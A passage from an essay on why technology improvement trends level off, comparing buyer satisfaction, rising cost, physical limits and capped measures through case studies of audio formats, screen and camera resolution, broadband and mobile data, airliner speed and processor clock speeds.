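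Naik agreed that progress might stall and later resume, but said he was writing about specific technologies whose growth people were extrapolating for another 30 years. A new field might also grow at a different rate. His answer seems right for someone forecasting a particular product. The reader's calculation assumes that the money comes back, but nobody had a reason to invest it in the iPod again. Money not spent on developing music players with more storage may have paid for better phone cameras, but that would not have made the forecast of a 160,000 GB iPod any more accurate.

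### Four reasons a curve flattens

An improvement curve can flatten because buyers are satisfied, costs are rising, the technology has reached a physical limit, or the measure can't go any higher. These causes have different consequences, so they are worth trying to tell apart.

Rising cost means that each gain takes more money or effort than the last, until even buyers who want it won't pay. In practice this is hard to separate from sufficient performance, because firms compare an improvement's value with its cost, and either can change. In 2014 a 1 TB USB stick cost about $3,000, according to Naik. Few people bought one, but at that price low sales don't show whether people had enough storage. Better evidence comes from Naik's friends, who told him they put little value on an extra 900 GB or so.

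A physical limit may apply to only one way of making a product. In the 1970s, some disk makers thought they were nearing the limit on how much data they could pack onto disks coated with iron oxide particles. Christensen showed that density on these disks, used with the older kind of recording head, rose from 1 to 20 megabits per square inch between 1976 and 1989, then began to level off. But computer makers still wanted more storage. IBM and four other pioneers each spent more than $50 million and over eight years developing disks coated with a thin film of metal, which kept the trend going. If computer makers had already had enough capacity, it is hard to see who would have paid for this work. When buyers are satisfied, a trend can therefore end at the limit of one method, even if another method could have continued it.

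The fourth cause is that any score with a maximum flattens as it nears that maximum, even if the product keeps improving. The drug maker Eli Lilly reduced the impurities in its insulin from 50,000 parts per million in 1925 to 10 in 1980, a 5,000-fold improvement at a steady rate of about 14% a year. But purity rose only from 95% to 99.999%, so a chart of it would be nearly flat for most of the period. Plotting the remaining errors, or in this case the impurities, avoids the problem.

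To work out why improvement slowed, it helps to check whether buyers refused a better version, whether the price of a given level of performance kept falling, and whether firms moved their effort to other qualities.

| Cause | Better version refused? | Price kept falling? | Effort moved elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient performance | Yes, even for little extra money | Usually | Yes, to what buyers still pay for |
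| Rising cost | Yes, because it cost much more | Slowly, if at all | Often |
| Physical limit | No, nobody could make one | Possibly, as production improved | Often |
| Maximum of the measure | No, the scale has no higher value | Possibly | Not necessarily |

The most useful sign that buyers' needs have ended a trend is that buyers turn down a better version, provided the price is also known. A shift of effort to other improvements proves little by itself, because firms do this whenever progress on the main one gets difficult. If no better version is on sale, firms may be unable to make one or may expect nobody to buy it. In that case, it helps to check whether anyone sells better performance to specialists, or in a related product that uses the same parts.

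The iPod classic meets all three tests for sufficient performance fairly well. Apple replaced the 160 GB player with a thinner one that held less, while disks kept getting cheaper. Buyers' refusal of the extra storage is partly an inference, because it was Apple that withdrew the larger model.

Laptop disk capacity stalled while disk prices were falling only slowly, so the cause looks more like rising cost, made worse by laptop makers' move to flash. The largest iPhones fail the first test, because enough people evidently paid Apple's high markup on storage for the company to add a 2 TB model.

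## Sound, screens, cameras and broadband: trends that slowed near what people can use

Human hearing and sight change little from one generation to the next. Nobody can hear a tone above a certain pitch or see a dot below a certain size, so engineers can estimate in advance where further improvement will stop being noticeable. This applies most directly to sound and screens. The limit is harder to judge for cameras and broadband, because people also crop and enlarge photos, and use internet connections for more than watching video.

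### Sound

The compact disc, introduced in 1982, stores each stereo channel as 44,100 measurements (samples) a second, each 16 bits long. Recording a tone takes more than two samples for each cycle of its vibration, so a disc can hold frequencies up to just under 22,050 hertz (cycles a second). Young people with good hearing can hear up to about 20,000 hertz. The gap leaves room for a filter to remove frequencies above the disc's limit, which would otherwise turn into false lower ones in the recording. The exact rate comes from early digital recorders, which stored sound on video tape, with three samples on each of 245 picture lines, 60 times a second.

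The number of bits sets the gap between the loudest sound a CD can hold and its background noise. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 levels. Each extra bit doubles that number and adds about 6 decibels to the gap, so 16 bits give roughly 96 decibels. Reiss (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation*, notes that the range of human hearing may exceed 100 decibels, so in theory the CD may fall slightly short.

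Two better formats followed, Super Audio CD in 1999 and DVD-Audio in 2000. DVD-Audio could store 192,000 samples a second at 24 bits each, enough for frequencies nearly five times as high as anyone can hear.

In 2007, Meyer and Moran published the best-known test of whether people could hear the improvement, *Audibility of a CD-Standard A/D/A Loop Inserted into High-Resolution Audio Playback*. They played the new discs either directly or through a CD recorder that reduced the sound to CD quality. Listeners could switch between the direct sound, the reduced sound and a mystery source, and had to say which of the first two the mystery source matched. The test was double-blind, so nobody in the room knew the answer. About 60 members of the Boston Audio Society and many other people helped with the tests, which took about a year.

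Reiss later pooled 18 experiments, including this one. In all of them, pure guessing would give 50% correct answers.

| Listeners | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Moran, everyone | 554 | 49.8% |
| Meyer and Moran, audiophiles and recording engineers | 467 | 52.7% |
| Meyer and Moran, people who could hear above 15,000 hertz | 256 | 45.3% |
| Reiss, all 18 experiments | 12,645 | 53.3% |

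Two of Meyer and Moran's listeners identified the CD's background noise ten times out of ten when no music was playing and the volume was turned up by 14 decibels. At the normal setting, the loudest sound on a disc would have reached about 101 decibels. By a rough calculation, that puts the CD's noise near 5 decibels, below the main listening room's background noise of about 19 decibels. The extra 14 decibels raised the CD's noise to about the level of the room's, but music at that setting was often unbearably loud.

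Reiss found several weaknesses in the test. Some discs may not have contained any extra detail, and most listeners had no training. Guessing alone should also have given about nine of the 55 listeners at least seven right answers out of ten, but only three scored that well. The chance of so few is about 1%, which suggests that something besides guessing affected the answers. Meyer and Moran replied that they had not set out to do a rigorous statistical study.

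The pooled result of 53.3% is too far above 50% to be luck, but the effect is small. If listeners either hear a difference or guess, they heard it in about one trial in 15. Training helped a lot. Scientific American's *Human Ears Can Hear Better-Than-CD Quality (Just Barely)* gives a success rate of 60% for trained listeners, which by the same reasoning means they heard it in one trial in five. Reiss included every published experiment that gave him enough data, though Stereophile's *Hi-Rez Audio Distinguished in Blind Testing* mentions critics who thought the studies were cherry-picked. He allows that small studies that found no effect may never have been published. Most of the experiments also varied the sampling rate, so they don't show whether 24 bits sound better than 16.

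Who is right hardly matters to a manufacturer, because a difference that untrained people notice once in 15 attempts, while concentrating on it, is unlikely to sell many players.

Meyer and Moran wrote in 2007 that the new high-resolution discs, Super Audio CD and DVD-Audio, had not captured much of the market. *Emperor's New Sampling Rate*, a column in Mix, suggested that this failure might not matter if the discs sounded no better. Other things also held the discs back. The two formats were incompatible, and Sony's first Super Audio CD player cost about $5,000. But price can't be the whole explanation, because Sony's first PlayStation 3, released in 2006, could also play Super Audio CDs.

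Most of the new discs did sound better than most CDs, sometimes much better. Meyer and Moran attribute this to the engineers, who were working for a small group of careful listeners with good equipment. They didn't need to squeeze loud and quiet passages to nearly the same level, as engineers did on many ordinary CDs. The same recordings would apparently have sounded just as good on a CD.

Meanwhile most buyers moved to lower-quality sound. A four-minute song takes up about 42 megabytes on a CD, but Apple assumed 4 megabytes per song when it advertised the 2007 iPod. Compressed formats such as MP3 save most of this space by leaving out detail that louder sounds hide. Some people could hear the loss, especially in the early years, but they cared more about carrying a thousand songs in a pocket. Higher quality returned once it cost buyers nothing extra. In 2021 Apple added CD-quality and better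 versions to its music streaming service without raising the price.

### Screens

How sharp a screen looks depends on how far away it is, so researchers count pixels per degree of vision. A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. For a phone,

pixels per degree ≈ pixels per inch × distance in inches × 0.0175

On the standard eye chart, normal (20/20) vision corresponds to 60 pixels per degree. When Apple introduced the iPhone 4 in 2010, with a screen of 326 pixels per inch, Steve Jobs said the human eye could not distinguish more than about 300 pixels per inch at 10 to 12 inches. At 12 inches, 300 pixels per inch is 63 pixels per degree, so Jobs was using the eye-chart figure.

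That figure turned out to be too low. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured the limit with a 27-inch monitor on a motorised rail. They varied the resolution by moving the monitor closer or farther away, because a screen can show only its own resolution and whole-number fractions of it without processing that alters the picture. Eighteen people watched two short displays and said which one contained a pattern of very fine stripes. A computer then used their answers to choose the next resolution to test.

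The average limit was 94 pixels per degree for black and white stripes, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet. Some participants could see the stripes at up to 120. Twelve also compared sharp and slightly blurred text, with similar results. Most participants were students or lab members, with an average age of 25, so the limit for the whole population is probably lower. High-contrast stripes are also a severe test, since photographs rarely contain such strong contrast in their finest detail.

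Phone screens improved quickly up to this limit and then stopped. The last column of the table assumes a distance of 12 inches.

| Phone | Year | Pixels per inch | Pixels per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 2007 | 163 | 34 |
| iPhone 4 | 2010 | 326 | 68 |
| Sony Xperia Z5 Premium | 2015 | 806 | 169 |
| iPhone X | 2017 | 458 | 96 |
| Sony Xperia 1 | 2019 | 643 | 135 |
| Sony Xperia 1 VI | 2024 | 396 | 83 |
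| iPhone 17 | 2025 | 460 | 96 |

Apple doubled the pixel density of its phone screens in three years, then raised it by about 40% over the next seven and hardly changed it in the eight after that. The density levelled off almost exactly at the average limit of human vision that Ashraf and colleagues later measured. The match is partly luck, because the limit depends on how far away people hold their phones, and that varies.

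Sony's phones are better evidence that buyers had enough resolution. In 2015 Sony sold a phone with a 4K screen, which has nearly 4,000 pixels along its longer side. Its main line of expensive phones had 4K screens from 2019 to 2023, but in 2024 Sony went back to a much lower resolution. This resembles Apple's decision to drop the 160 GB iPod in 2008. Lowering the resolution saved power and processing time, but Sony evidently also expected few buyers to miss the extra pixels.

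Televisions reached the same point a little later. Verdict's *Pixels count in black and white* dates the spread of 4K screens to about 2014 and says 8K followed less than a decade later. 8K has twice as many pixels in each direction. Samsung began selling 8K televisions in 2018. Webb's *The history of telecoms is at an end* described supply and demand for 8K as weak in 2024. There has been very little to watch in 8K, which would discourage buyers even if they could see the difference.

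Most viewers couldn't see a benefit from 8K. Ashraf and colleagues found little benefit from more than 1.3 screen heights away, though that limit may be slightly too strict. At 94 pixels per degree, the eye stops making out individual pixels at about 1.3 screen heights for 8K and 2.5 for 4K. Between those distances, someone with average eyesight in the study might still see some of 8K's improvement over 4K, but farther away the two would look the same. From a sofa three metres away, they would need a screen of nearly 100 inches before 8K could make any difference.

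Virtual-reality headsets still need many more pixels, because their displays cover most of the field of view. According to Road to VR's *Cambridge & Meta Study Raises the Bar for ‘Retinal Resolution’ in XR*, few come close to even 60 pixels per degree. Covering 100 degrees at 94 pixels per degree takes 9,400 pixels across for each eye, about two and a half times as many as a 4K television has. So display makers still have a reason to make smaller pixels, even though phone and television buyers have little use for them.

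### Cameras

A camera's resolution is the number of pixels in each picture, given in megapixels (millions of pixels). Doubling the detail both horizontally and vertically takes four times as many pixels, so the pixel count rises faster than the sharpness.

The eye's limit gives a rough idea of how many pixels a photo needs. Suppose a photo fills 40 degrees of a person's view, as a large print does from less than one and a half times its width away. At 94 pixels per degree, a photo in the usual 4:3 shape needs 3,760 pixels across and 2,820 down, or about 11 megapixels. A 4K television can show only 8.3 megapixels. More pixels are useful mainly to people who crop their photos or look closely at very large prints.

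Compact cameras passed this level in the late 2000s. Canon's PowerShot G series, aimed at keen amateurs, went from 3.3 megapixels in 2000 to 14.7 in 2008. In 2009 Canon cut the next model to 10 megapixels and promoted its better pictures in dim light. The sensor stayed the same size, so each pixel could be larger and collect more light.

Canon's retreat is weaker evidence than Sony's that buyers had enough, because the extra pixels were making some pictures worse, so either a physical limit or satisfied buyers could explain it. But buyers were willing to accept fewer pixels. In the following years most people gave up compact cameras for the phones they were already carrying, even though the phones took lower-resolution pictures.

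The iPhone's main camera then followed a similar path. It went from 2 megapixels in 2007 to 8 in 2011, doubling every two years, and reached 12 in 2015. It stayed at 12 until the iPhone 14 Pro moved to 48 in 2022. Samsung's phones reached 108 megapixels in 2020 and 200 in 2023.

The megapixel count of phone cameras quadrupled in 2022, though a forecaster a year earlier might have concluded that it had reached its ceiling. The resolution of the photos people kept changed much less. In normal use, Samsung's 200-megapixel camera merges each block of 16 pixels and saves a 12-megapixel photo. The iPhone 14 Pro merged blocks of four and also saved 12 megapixels, though the next year's iPhones saved 24. Nokia had used the same idea in 2012, in a phone with a 41-megapixel camera that normally saved 5-megapixel photos.

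Manufacturers had found new uses for the pixels. In good light, a phone can zoom without another lens by using only the middle of a high-resolution sensor. In dim light, it merges pixels to reduce graininess. A figure like 200 megapixels also looks impressive in advertisements.

Those extra pixels add much less detail than you would expect from their number, because even a perfect lens spreads a point of light into a small blurred disc. In Samsung's 2023 phone, the disc is at least 2.3 thousandths of a millimetre across, nearly four times the width of a pixel. So megapixel counts rose again partly because they were no longer a good measure of what the camera could record.

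While phone cameras stayed at 12 megapixels, phone makers improved almost everything else about them. They used larger sensors and brighter lenses, reduced blur from shaking hands, and added separate lenses for wide and distant views. They also wrote software that combines several quick exposures into one picture, making handheld photos possible in near darkness. These improvements helped with nearly every photo, whereas few people needed more megapixels.

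### Broadband and mobile data

William Webb, a telecommunications engineer and visiting professor at the University of Southampton, argues that broadband and mobile networks have also reached the point where most people have enough. He makes this claim about both speed and the amount of data people use, but the evidence for the two is very different.

Webb bases his estimate of the speed people need on video, because it uses the most data and a person can watch only one stream at a time. Netflix recommended about 15 megabits a second for 4K and 3 for ordinary high definition. A household watching one 4K stream and two in high definition would need 21 megabits a second, about 2% of a gigabit connection (Webb says 5%, which seems to be a slip). Both recommendations had fallen since 2016, when they were 25 and 5 megabits a second.

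Web pages stop loading noticeably faster above about 20 megabits a second, because the browser spends most of the loading time waiting for distant servers to reply. Webb estimates that a home needs at most about 50 megabits a second, even with several people online at once.

This leaves out large downloads. A 100 GB video game takes nearly four and a half hours at 50 megabits a second but 13 minutes at a gigabit, so faster lines do save people time, but only occasionally. Even so, such downloads are common enough to show up in national traffic. Computer Weekly's *UK broadband revolution shows no sign of slowing down* (2026) reported that an update to the game Fortnite caused the busiest day of 2025 on the network of Openreach, which runs most of Britain's telephone and broadband lines.

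Yet speeds have kept rising past Webb's level. Ofcom's *Further findings from our latest look at the nation’s connectivity* (2026) put the average maximum download speed in the UK at 370 megabits a second, up 30% in a year. That is more than seven times what Webb thinks a home needs. At 30% a year, speeds double about every two years and eight months.

Low prices for faster connections explain much of this. According to Advanced Television's *Ofcom: Broadband prices drop 6%* (2026), many UK customers could switch to a faster full-fibre line for the same price or less. Newer network companies were undercutting the established ones, forcing them to cut prices. Adner and Levinthal's simulation produced the same pattern, with rival firms offering ever better products to buyers who would pay almost nothing extra for them. Buyers have accepted higher speeds, but this doesn't show that they needed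 them.

Many households also seem indifferent to faster broadband. Ofcom's *Nine in 10 homes can now get gigabit broadband* (2026) found that 51% of households with access to full fibre had signed up for it. Many of the rest could have switched at no extra cost. Some may dislike changing provider, but anyone frustrated by a slow connection would have had good reason to make the effort.

#### How fast data use is growing

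Webb's second claim, made in 2016, was that mobile data use would follow an S-curve because people would run out of time to watch more video on their devices. By 2023, annual growth had fallen from about 75% to 20% in ten years, or about 5.5 percentage points a year. He expected growth to reach zero around 2027. In slides from March 2025, published by the Australian telecommunications society TelSoc, he still expected zero growth before the end of the decade, though he noted that Australia's figures did not fit the pattern.

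The table extends his straight line and compares it with reported growth in global mobile traffic. The 2024 figure comes from *Mobile data traffic* (2025), a page by the Swiss telecoms regulator ComCom. The other figures come from the network equipment maker Ericsson (2025, 2026) and compare each third quarter with the one a year earlier.

| Year | Growth on Webb's line | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|
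| 2024 | 14.5% | about 20–25% |
| 2025 | 9% | 20% |
| 2026 | 3.5% | 22% |

Ericsson's *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026* shows the growth rate of mobile data traffic edging upwards from early 2025, after years of decline. Growth had been expected to fade away by then. Ericsson has an interest in rising traffic, but the research firm Analysys Mason, whose data Webb had used in his slides, found the same change. Wood, in *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up*, called the change surprising and wrote that AI was not the cause.

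The method was also flawed because a growth rate that falls in a straight line eventually drops below zero, which would mean traffic starting to shrink in 2027. Webb wrote that an S-curve would produce exactly this straight-line fall, but on a logistic curve the growth rate falls gradually toward zero and never reaches it.

Part of the growth comes from fixed wireless access, which is home broadband over a mobile network. When a household switches from cable to fixed wireless, mobile traffic rises even if nobody watches more video. Ericsson's latest forecast implies that fixed wireless carries about 30% of mobile network traffic. In the UK, mobile data use rose by 18% in 2025, according to Ofcom's *Brits devour data at record levels* (2025), and thinkbroadband noted that this was the same rate as the year before. Computer Weekly's *Fibre flies as improved 5G sees record UK mobile data consumption*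 identified fixed wireless as a significant cause of the UK growth.

Ericsson names India and North America as the main sources of the increase. Growth in India partly reflects people getting smartphones and better networks, so it is weak evidence about whether established users have enough. Growth in North America is a bigger problem for Webb's argument because nearly everyone there already had a smartphone, although home broadband over mobile networks has also been growing there.

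His ceiling also looks too low. Ericsson expects the average smartphone to use 25 GB of mobile data a month by the end of 2026. Someone who watched four hours of high-definition video a day over a mobile network would use about 160 GB a month, more than six times as much. Most people watch much of their video over Wi-Fi and will never get near 160 GB, but they still have time in the day to use more mobile data than they do.

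Traffic on fixed lines fits Webb's forecast much better. He put its global growth at around 10% a year in 2024, and traffic on Openreach's network rose by only 4.8% in 2025. Traffic on its full-fibre lines grew by 40% that year, so people were mostly moving their existing use to faster connections. Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026) put the average UK home's use at 583 GB in July 2025, an average of less than 2 megabits a second over the month.

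#### The industry's replies

Telecoms companies argue that new uses will keep demand growing. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, forecasts that mobile traffic will more than quadruple by 2030, to over 5,400 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). If that is a yearly total, it equals 450 exabytes a month, compared with the 229 a month that Ericsson reported for the third quarter of 2026. Traffic would have to grow by about 19% a year to meet the forecast, slightly less than the 22% it grew in the past year.

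Ericsson expects growth to slow. It forecasts that traffic will increase 2.4-fold between 2026 and 2032, or about 16% a year, with data use per smartphone growing by only 11% a year. It made a similar forecast of 16% a year in November 2025, but traffic grew by 22% in the next year. Ericsson, which sells the equipment, and the critic who thinks the industry needs less of it have both recently underestimated demand.

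The industry's main hope is AI. At one operator that Ericsson studied, generative AI's share of mobile traffic rose fivefold in 18 months, but only from 0.06% to 0.31%. That rate can't last, since it would take the share past 100% in about five and a half years. Ericsson warned against assuming the same growth elsewhere. It expects AI to affect uploads more than downloads, since an assistant that sees through a phone's camera has to upload video. Computer Weekly's *Uplink traffic gains momentum as 5G subscriptions top three billion* reported that uploads were growing faster than downloads at 43 of 55 operators, mainly because of video calls, shared clips and online storage.

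Webb answers people who expect new uses to appear by pointing to his good record of predicting them. In a 2001 book, he forecast that by 2020 people would check in for flights and order coffee with a portable device. He also argues that investors will no longer pay for faster networks in the hope that a use will turn up. He may be right about the investors, but growth would then stop for lack of money, and people might still want more.

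### Ranking the four cases

Satisfied needs explain the history of sound best and that of mobile data worst.

| Rank | Case | Better version on sale | What buyers did | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Super Audio CD and DVD-Audio, from 1999 | Mostly ignored them and moved to compressed files | Rival formats, expensive early players |
| 2 | Screens | 4K phones from 2015, 8K televisions from 2018 | Mostly bought lower resolutions | Power use, little to watch in 8K |
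| 3 | Cameras | Compacts above 14 megapixels, later phones with up to 200 | Switched to phones with fewer pixels, then bought more pixels but mostly kept smaller photos | Noise and lens blur |
| 4 | Broadband and mobile data | Gigabit lines, faster mobile networks | Often took faster lines when they cost no more, and used more mobile data | Price competition, home broadband over mobile networks |

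Sound is the strongest case because listening tests found almost no audible benefit from further improvements, and buyers then chose files with a tenth of the data. The case for screens is nearly as strong. Phone screens levelled off close to a measured limit of eyesight, but some people can see finer detail, and a lack of 8K films may have hurt sales of 8K screens as much as the limits of eyesight did.

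Photos with 12 megapixels remained common for so long because they met people's needs. Those needs had less to do with the number of pixels on the camera's sensor, which first stalled partly because smaller pixels made noisier pictures, then rose again when software gave them another use.

Broadband speeds and traffic have not slowed in the way we would expect once people have what they need. Connection speeds are probably well above what most homes need, yet they are still rising by 30% a year. Mobile traffic is growing by 22% a year, and only traffic on fixed lines is growing slowly enough to look much like the plateau Webb described.

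## Airliners and processors: trends that slowed because each gain cost more

Someone who can't see extra pixels gains nothing from them, but nearly everyone would take a shorter flight or a faster computer at the same price. Yet airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, and processor clock speeds almost stopped rising around 2005. Engineers could build faster ones, but the airliners burned too much fuel and the processors gave off too much heat.

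### Airliner speed

Most of the speeds below come from Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers by Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking site. The last column gives the time needed to travel 5,500 km, roughly the distance from London to New York, at each speed.

| Airliner | Period | Speed (km/h) | Hours for 5,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers G 24 | 1920s | 170 | 32 |
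| DC-3 | 1930s | 333 | 17 |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1940s | 480 | 11 |
| Boeing 707 | 1950s | nearly 1,000 | 5.5 |
| Boeing 2707 | cancelled in 1971 | 2,900 (planned) | 1.9 |
| Concorde | 1976–2003 | about 2,150 | 2.6 |
| Boeing 787 | 2010s | about 900 | 6 |

Between about 1925 and 1958 the speed of airliners rose almost sixfold, doubling every 13 years or so. If it had kept doubling at that pace, an airliner in 2026 would fly at about 38,000 km/h, which is faster than a spacecraft orbiting the Earth. The 787 is in fact a little slower than the 707. (The 707's figure is close to its maximum, and its most economical cruising speed was about 885 km/h, so it is safer to say that speed has stayed level.)

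Each doubling of speed also saves less time than the one before. Going from 480 to 1,000 km/h cuts six hours from the crossing, but going from 1,000 to 2,150 cuts only three. Faster planes don't shorten the time spent getting to the airport and waiting there.

### Why flying faster than sound costs so much

The drag on an aircraft is

D = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area and C is the drag coefficient, which depends on the aircraft's shape and on how close it is to the speed of sound. At a fixed height, doubling the speed quadruples the drag. It takes eight times the power, because the engines have to overcome four times the force over twice the distance each second.

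Until the 1950s, designers avoided much of the extra drag from flying faster by designing aircraft to fly higher. At 12 km the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so an aircraft can fly twice as fast with the same drag. Lift depends on density and speed in the same way, so it also stays the same. Once aircraft had pressurised cabins and engines that worked in thin air, they could fly much faster without burning much more fuel per kilometre.

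This stops working near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at that height. Air speeds up as it flows over the wing, so some of it passes the speed of sound while the aircraft is still below it. Shock waves form there, and making them takes energy. The drag coefficient can more than double between 85% and 100% of the speed of sound. Swept-back wings delay this rise, and most large jets cruise at about 85%, just before drag starts to rise steeply.

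A slender aircraft with powerful engines can push through to higher speeds, but it still pays more for its lift. In level flight lift equals weight, so

drag = weight / lift-to-drag ratio

The lift-to-drag ratio was about 17 for a Boeing 747 and about 7 for Concorde at twice the speed of sound. Halfway across the Atlantic, a 747 weighed about 260 tonnes and Concorde about 140, so the 747's drag was about 15 tonnes and Concorde's about 20. At twice the speed of sound, Concorde's engines turned about 40% of the fuel's energy into useful work, compared with about 30% for the 747's engines at its own cruising speed. The two aircraft therefore burned about the same amount of fuel, between 11 and 12 kg per kilometre. But the 747 had about 400 seats and Concorde had 100, so Concorde used about four times as much fuel per seat.

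### The 2707 and Concorde

In the 1960s airlines and manufacturers expected passengers to pay for the extra speed. Boeing put its best engineers on the 2707, which was designed to fly at almost three times the speed of sound. According to Cegłowski, the less favoured engineers worked on the 747, which Boeing saw as a stopgap that would carry freight once the faster aircraft arrived. The 747 has a hump to make loading freight easier.

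The US government was paying for much of the 2707. President Kennedy had committed the country to a supersonic airliner in 1963, a year after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. Congress cut off the money in 1971. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes the opposition, which included economists who doubted that the aircraft would pay for itself and scientists who feared that its exhaust would damage the ozone layer. The physicist William Shurcliff led a campaign against the aircraft's noise.

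An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a cone of compressed air behind it. People on the ground all along the route hear a sonic boom as the edge of the cone passes over them. Shurcliff estimated that the aircraft of his day would affect a strip 40 to 60 miles wide.

For six months in 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, exposed residents of Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day, starting at 7 a.m., to test how they would react. The FAA received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 claims for damage. The share of residents who felt more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56% during the test, while the share who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%. The FAA treated the final 73% as good news, even though tolerance was falling and a supersonic airline network would have made the noise for decades.

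In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the ban was a response to sonic booms, not to speed itself. Researchers had not found a level of boom that people would accept, and nobody could control booms well enough to enforce a limit.

Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, mostly over the ocean. It cut the flight from New York to London from about seven hours to three and a half. In 1997 a return ticket cost $7,995, more than 30 times the cheapest fare. A passenger who chose Concorde over the cheapest fare would have paid about $1,100 extra for each hour saved. Many of Concorde's passengers would otherwise have flown first class, so they paid much less extra for each hour, but there were never many first-class travelers.

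### Were ordinary jets good enough?

Cegłowski gave three reasons why airliners stopped getting faster. Higher speeds brought diminishing returns because they required exotic materials and vast amounts of fuel. They also had unexpected drawbacks, such as noise and damage to the ozone layer. Finally, existing jets were good enough, because very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. He had just flown from Switzerland to San Francisco in eleven hours for about $1,000, and although he found the flight uncomfortable and boring, he thought that reaching anywhere in the world within a day was plenty.

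His last reason is true only at the prices on offer. Travellers regularly pay more for a direct flight than for one with a connection, which suggests they care about saving a few hours. If Concorde had charged the same fares as a 747, most transatlantic passengers would surely have taken it. Buyers turned down the extra speed because it cost too much, so the slowdown looks more like a result of rising cost than of airliners already being fast enough. In the audio tests, by contrast, most people could not hear the improvement, so a lower price would not have given them a reason to choose it.

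Saving three and a half hours would have attracted little interest on a flight that once took more than 30 hours, but it halves a seven-hour flight. Even so, most people valued that saving at less than several hundred dollars, let alone several thousand. Airlines did better by buying larger and cheaper aircraft, which allowed people to fly who had never been able to afford it.

A ban, like the one on supersonic flight, can also slow improvement. Buyers may want the better product, and a company may be able to sell it at a profit, while it harms people who take no part in the sale. A supersonic flight saves its passengers time but rattles the windows of people below. If a ban is the main obstacle, we would expect the product to do well wherever it remains legal, and to improve quickly once the ban ends.

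Supersonic flight did badly even where it was legal. Ocean routes stayed open throughout Concorde's 27 years in service, but only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, operated it as a regular supersonic service. Congress had abandoned the 2707 two years before the ban. This evidence isn't conclusive, because anger about the noise had helped to end the 2707. The ban then closed every route between American cities, so a manufacturer would have had to recover its development costs from fewer aircraft. But fuel bills would have been high over land too, so I expect airlines would have found supersonic flight hard to sell even without the ban.

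### Supersonic flight in 2026

The second test may be possible soon. In June 2025 the president ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December. The agency missed that date but published a proposed rule in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). A bill with a similar aim was pending in the Senate that month, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). The ban stays in force until the FAA issues a final rule or Congress changes the law.

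The proposal would let aircraft fly at any speed as long as the boom's pressure at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. According to figures in Popular Science, Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, or 18 times the limit.

An aircraft can meet this limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels at about 1,225 km/h in the warm air near the ground and about 1,060 km/h in the colder air at cruising height. The shock wave moves forward with the aircraft, so at 1,150 km/h, for example, it bends upwards as it enters the warmer air below and never reaches the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025 with a small test aircraft.

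The method therefore works up to roughly 1,200 km/h in still air, a third faster than today's airliners. That would save a little over an hour on a 4,000 km flight across the United States. FAA officials rejected a higher limit for now, even for aircraft shaped to soften the boom, because they want more research. They also have to set noise limits for take-off and landing before a manufacturer can get a new design approved in the normal way.

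Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at about 1,770 km/h over the sea, at fares comparable to today's business class. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reported 130 orders and pre-orders from three airlines. UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* reported that the airlines have paid deposits of an undisclosed size and can buy the aircraft if it is ready, so these orders are weaker evidence of demand than firm purchases would be. The head of United, one of the three airlines, put the chance of Overture ever entering commercial service at 50%.

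The engine makers were more sceptical. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney weren't interested, so Boom decided to build its own engine. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026. The company had aimed to carry passengers in 2029 but now says it may take a year or two longer.

Boom plans to help pay for Overture by first selling a version of its engine to AI data centres as a power generator. In September it lost a $1.25 billion order for 29 of these generators, though it says it has other customers.

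### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The table lists some of Intel's fastest or best-known desktop processors. From 2011 onwards, the speed listed is the highest the chip can reach for short periods, usually on only one or two of its cores, the units that can each run a program by themselves.

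| Processor | Year | Top clock speed (GHz) | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium | 1993 | 0.066 | 1 |
| Pentium III | 2000 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Pentium 4 | 2002 | 3.06 | 1 |
| Pentium 4 | 2004 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Core 2 Extreme | 2006 | 2.93 | 2 |
| Core i7-2600K | 2011 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Core i9-9900K | 2018 | 5.0 | 8 |
| Core i9-14900KS | 2024 | 6.2 | 24 |
| Core Ultra 9 285K | 2024 | 5.7 | 24 |

Clock speed rose 58-fold between 1993 and 2004, doubling every two years. Over the next 20 years it rose by 63%, and then it fell. If it had kept doubling every two years after 2004, it would have reached about 7,800 GHz in 2026. Light would travel only 0.04 mm in one tick of such a clock, so a signal could not cross the chip within a tick.

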